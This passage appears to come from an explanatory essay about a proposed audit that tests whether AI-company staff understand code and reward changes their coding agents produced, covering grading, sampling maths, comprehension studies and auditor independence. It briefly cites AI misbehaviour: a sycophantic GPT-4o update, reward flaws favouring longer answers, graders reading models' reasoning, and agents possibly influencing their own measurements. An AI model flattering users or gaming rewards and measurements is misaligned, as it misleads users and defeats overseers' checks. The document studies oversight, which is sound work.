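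The gap appeared only at the follow-up question, which is the best argument for a live examination over a questionnaire. The auditor's request to see the code also helped. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, distinguishes a coherent account of how someone developed a program from a correct explanation of what the program does. The lead had given a coherent account, and only a comparison with the code showed that part of it was wrong.

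### Grades, pauses and appeals

An audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important parts, or gaps in knowledge that arose when someone left the team, and it comes with a deadline for closing them.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including systems that only its own staff use. A senior executive becomes responsible for the remedy, and the auditors check it before lifting the pause. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the releases its failures affected.

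The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new examination would give the team more time to study. The pause continues during the appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues want the process to be blameless, so a failed audit should not affect anyone's performance review. They intend this to stop the contributors from becoming the moral crumple zones that Elish described.

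A pause could be very expensive. If the failed contribution is part of the code that trains a company's next model, the company would have to delay that model. The expense gives people a strong reason to keep up with their agents' work, but it also gives managers a strong reason to argue that a gap was minor and deserved only a conditional pass.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small part of a company's work. If a share p of all contributions would fail an audit, one random audit finds no failure with probability 1 − p, and n random audits find none with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

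The middle columns of this table are from the paper, and the last one follows from the formula.

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance | Chance with 17 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 58% |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 83% |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 99% |

Seventeen audits a quarter would almost certainly expose a company where people had lost track of 25% of the work. If the share were 5%, seventeen audits would expose the company only slightly more than half the time, and reaching the same confidence would take 90. For such companies, the auditors would have to rely more on warning signs.

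Seventeen passes in a row would not prove much either. If 16% of contributions would fail, a company would still get such a run about one time in twenty.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, so that the result of one audit doesn't help predict the next. Suppose nobody in a quarter of the teams understands their agents' work, while every other team understands all of it. If the auditors draw their 17 contributions at random from the whole company, the formula still works. But auditors must learn how each part of a company works before they can examine it, so they may prefer to do several audits in one place. If they did all 17 in four randomly chosen teams, the chance of finding a failure would fall from 99% to 1 − 0.75^4, or 68%, because they would learn nothing new from a second audit of the same team.

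It also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 at the 25% rate, and 182 instead of 90 at the 5% rate.

Random audits are also much more likely to find some failure than a particular one. If a company completes 1,000 contributions in a quarter, 17 random audits cover 1.7% of them, so any particular badly understood reward change has a 98.3% chance of being missed. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to detect a general loss of understanding, and a small sample can be enough for that, but it can't replace reviewing each change before it takes effect.

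### Is there a minimum level of understanding?

The idea that people need a minimum of understanding comes from Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Position* argues that oversight becomes empty when the overseer's understanding falls below the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. A person above the threshold can find errors in work that looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. All three abilities are necessary, so a reviewer who is excellent at finding errors but never notices the limits of their own knowledge would still be below the threshold.

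They expect people to cross the threshold without noticing. While the AI works well, the tests pass and people can release changes they can't explain. When something breaks, someone has to work out which assumption was wrong.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly instead of getting gradually worse. They illustrate this with a diagram, but they don't measure the threshold at which it collapses or give a value for it. They respond to the objection that the idea is too abstract by saying that each field has to work out its own version. For software engineers, they suggest tests taken without AI help, such as diagnosing a planted bug, tracing the causes of a past incident, or explaining which properties of a program must always hold.

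Researchers have since used such tests. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small browser game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code. The students with the agent finished faster and their games met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Across all the students, how well a game worked was a poor predictor of how well the student understood its code.

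The students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better because they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that advantage, the agent group did worse. A company that tested understanding by asking questions would have ranked the two groups differently from one that simply asked them to extend the code.

The difference was smaller in a test that used planted errors. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested 35 students, academics and developers, who wrote one short program alone and another with a language model, then searched both for errors the researchers had added. On average they found 11% more errors in the program they had written themselves, and finished searching it 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task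 understood significantly less.

These experiments show that understanding can be measured and that AI help can reduce it. Neither tested whether people suddenly become much worse at catching flaws when their understanding falls below some level. To find out, researchers would have to compare people at many levels of understanding. Suppose that people who can answer 80%, 60% and 40% of an auditor's questions catch 70%, 50% and 30% of serious flaws, respectively. The decline is steady, so any minimum level of understanding is a choice about how many missed flaws to accept. If they instead caught 70%, 65% and 5%, there would be a real threshold between the last two groups.

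There may also be no single adequate level of understanding. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), the level depends on who needs the understanding, what it is about and what it is for. An engineer deciding whether to stop a training run may need to know much less about the code than one repairing it.

A company could instead test directly whether its reviewers catch flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch without help. The paper also describes a simple warning sign: a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes. Planting faults comes closer to measuring whether approval is substantive than an oral examination does. But an auditor conducting an examination can follow up on an odd answer, which may expose a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

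### Understanding a change and still getting it wrong

In the paper's other invented audit, an engineer sees a benchmark result swing by six points. The engineer repeats the test with a new random seed on a different machine, gets a normal result and reports only that one. When questioned, the engineer can list possible causes of the swing but can't justify leaving out the first result. The team still passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because it understood what it had done and could see the weakness once the auditor pointed it out.

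Bodkin and colleagues separate poor judgement from poor understanding because they want a failed audit to mean that people have lost track of their work, and because they don't want to give teams a reason to hide mistakes. This is sensible when testing people, but it means a pass is weak evidence that the change itself is sound.

This matters most for reward changes, where the danger is often the model's behaviour itself and the exemption covers only the causes of that behaviour. An auditor could fairly ask the engineer in the mathematics example what happens to the penalty on long wrong answers, because that concerns how the code behaves, but the auditor would have to think of the question. Before Liu, Chen and colleagues exposed the flaw in 2025, a team that mistook longer answers for better reasoning would have met the industry's usual standard and probably passed the test.

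The team behind the sycophantic version of GPT-4o might have passed too. Its members could presumably have explained each reward signal and each test. The problem came from several changes combined, so an audit of any one of them could easily have missed it. An audit of the whole update would have been more likely to catch it, particularly if someone had asked why no test measured sycophancy.

An audit would have helped most with the accidental grading of models' reasoning. Anyone who deeply understands the reward code should be able to say which text the grader reads. An auditor who asked this and checked the answer against the code could have found the error at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, if the audit had happened to cover an affected task.

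### Would it work in practice?

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which two outside auditors would do at least 22 audits in about three months. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or roughly 45 per audit, and 150 hours of the company's, or roughly seven per audit. At that rate, the 90 audits needed for the 5% case would take about eight auditors working full-time for a quarter.

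The pilot would test whether auditors agree when they grade separately, before comparing notes. The target is 90% agreement, which may be hard to reach. *Explain Your Code* (2026) notes that oral examinations of students are expensive and difficult to grade consistently. It also describes a university course in which a panel of AI graders agreed poorly until they consulted one another.

Bodkin and colleagues say that if the auditors found few gaps, the pilot couldn't distinguish between staff who understood their work well and an examination that was too easy. One way to test whether the audits detect gaps would be to plant a few contributions that the team had deliberately not studied.

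Auditors may also depend on the company they examine. Internal auditors could be pressured not to delay a release, and outside auditors may need the company's fees or its permission to return. There are few leading AI companies, so an audit firm that lost one as a client would have trouble replacing it. The proposed remedy is a law that requires outside audits and doesn't let the company choose its auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even well-placed auditors may struggle to keep up.

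People might cram for the examination, though short notice and the auditors' freedom to leave their agenda make this harder. Cramming would at least leave somebody who understands the code, but it would conceal that the original approval was uninformed. Auditors are therefore supposed to look for evidence from the time, such as records of why the team made a decision, but agents can write those records too. Logs of what people asked their agents during the work would be better evidence, because they show whether anyone questioned the results.

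Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful. They cite Mosier and colleagues, but in that study, telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. An audit that can stop a release is a stronger incentive than an experimenter's warning, but its blameless rules weaken the incentive for each individual by design.

Competition could weaken the system, because a company that pauses a release while its rivals carry on may decide to lower the pass mark. Bodkin and colleagues answer that company leaders have their own reasons to fear losing track of their research, and that a rule binding every company would be the strongest protection. Until there is such a rule, each company would set the consequences of a failed audit in its own safety framework. California's law would oblige the company to follow its framework, but the company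 could choose lenient consequences.

### Changes that nobody can explain

A strict reading of the audit rules would forbid some useful changes. To pass on implementation, a team must be able to explain why its code works, even if the code comes with a proof. Google's engineers might not have been able to do that for the counterintuitive circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed, even with proof that it computed the right function.

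Bodkin and colleagues give two replies. One is that the rule requires the depth of understanding people already expected of research teams before agents did the work, and that the volume of AI output becomes a problem long before its difficulty does. If so, the rule would block few changes today, and most teams that failed could pass by spending more time on their work. This reply will get weaker as agents produce more of what Wen and colleagues called "alien" solutions.

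The other reply is that a company should not rely on AI to check AI until someone has made a strong safety case for doing so. Even some research groups that want to automate AI research completely accept that doing it safely is an unsolved problem. On this view, it is acceptable to give up some useful changes in the meantime.

That argument is persuasive for a reward signal, where nobody can yet prove that the result will be good, but much less so for a faster kernel, whose results engineers can compare with the old one's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a more permissive view of oversight, holding that a reviewer needs evidence, time and authority but need not understand every internal computation. Automated checks and limits on what a system may do can cover the rest.

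The audit could allow for this and keep its main requirement. For a circuit with a proof, the auditors could ask what the theorem states, who checked that it describes the right function, and what the proof doesn't cover. A team that couldn't answer would fail, even if every engineer in it could recite how the circuit was found. For a reward change, the auditors could ask the team what behaviour it had measured, what result would have made it refuse the change, and whether the agent could have influenced the measurement.
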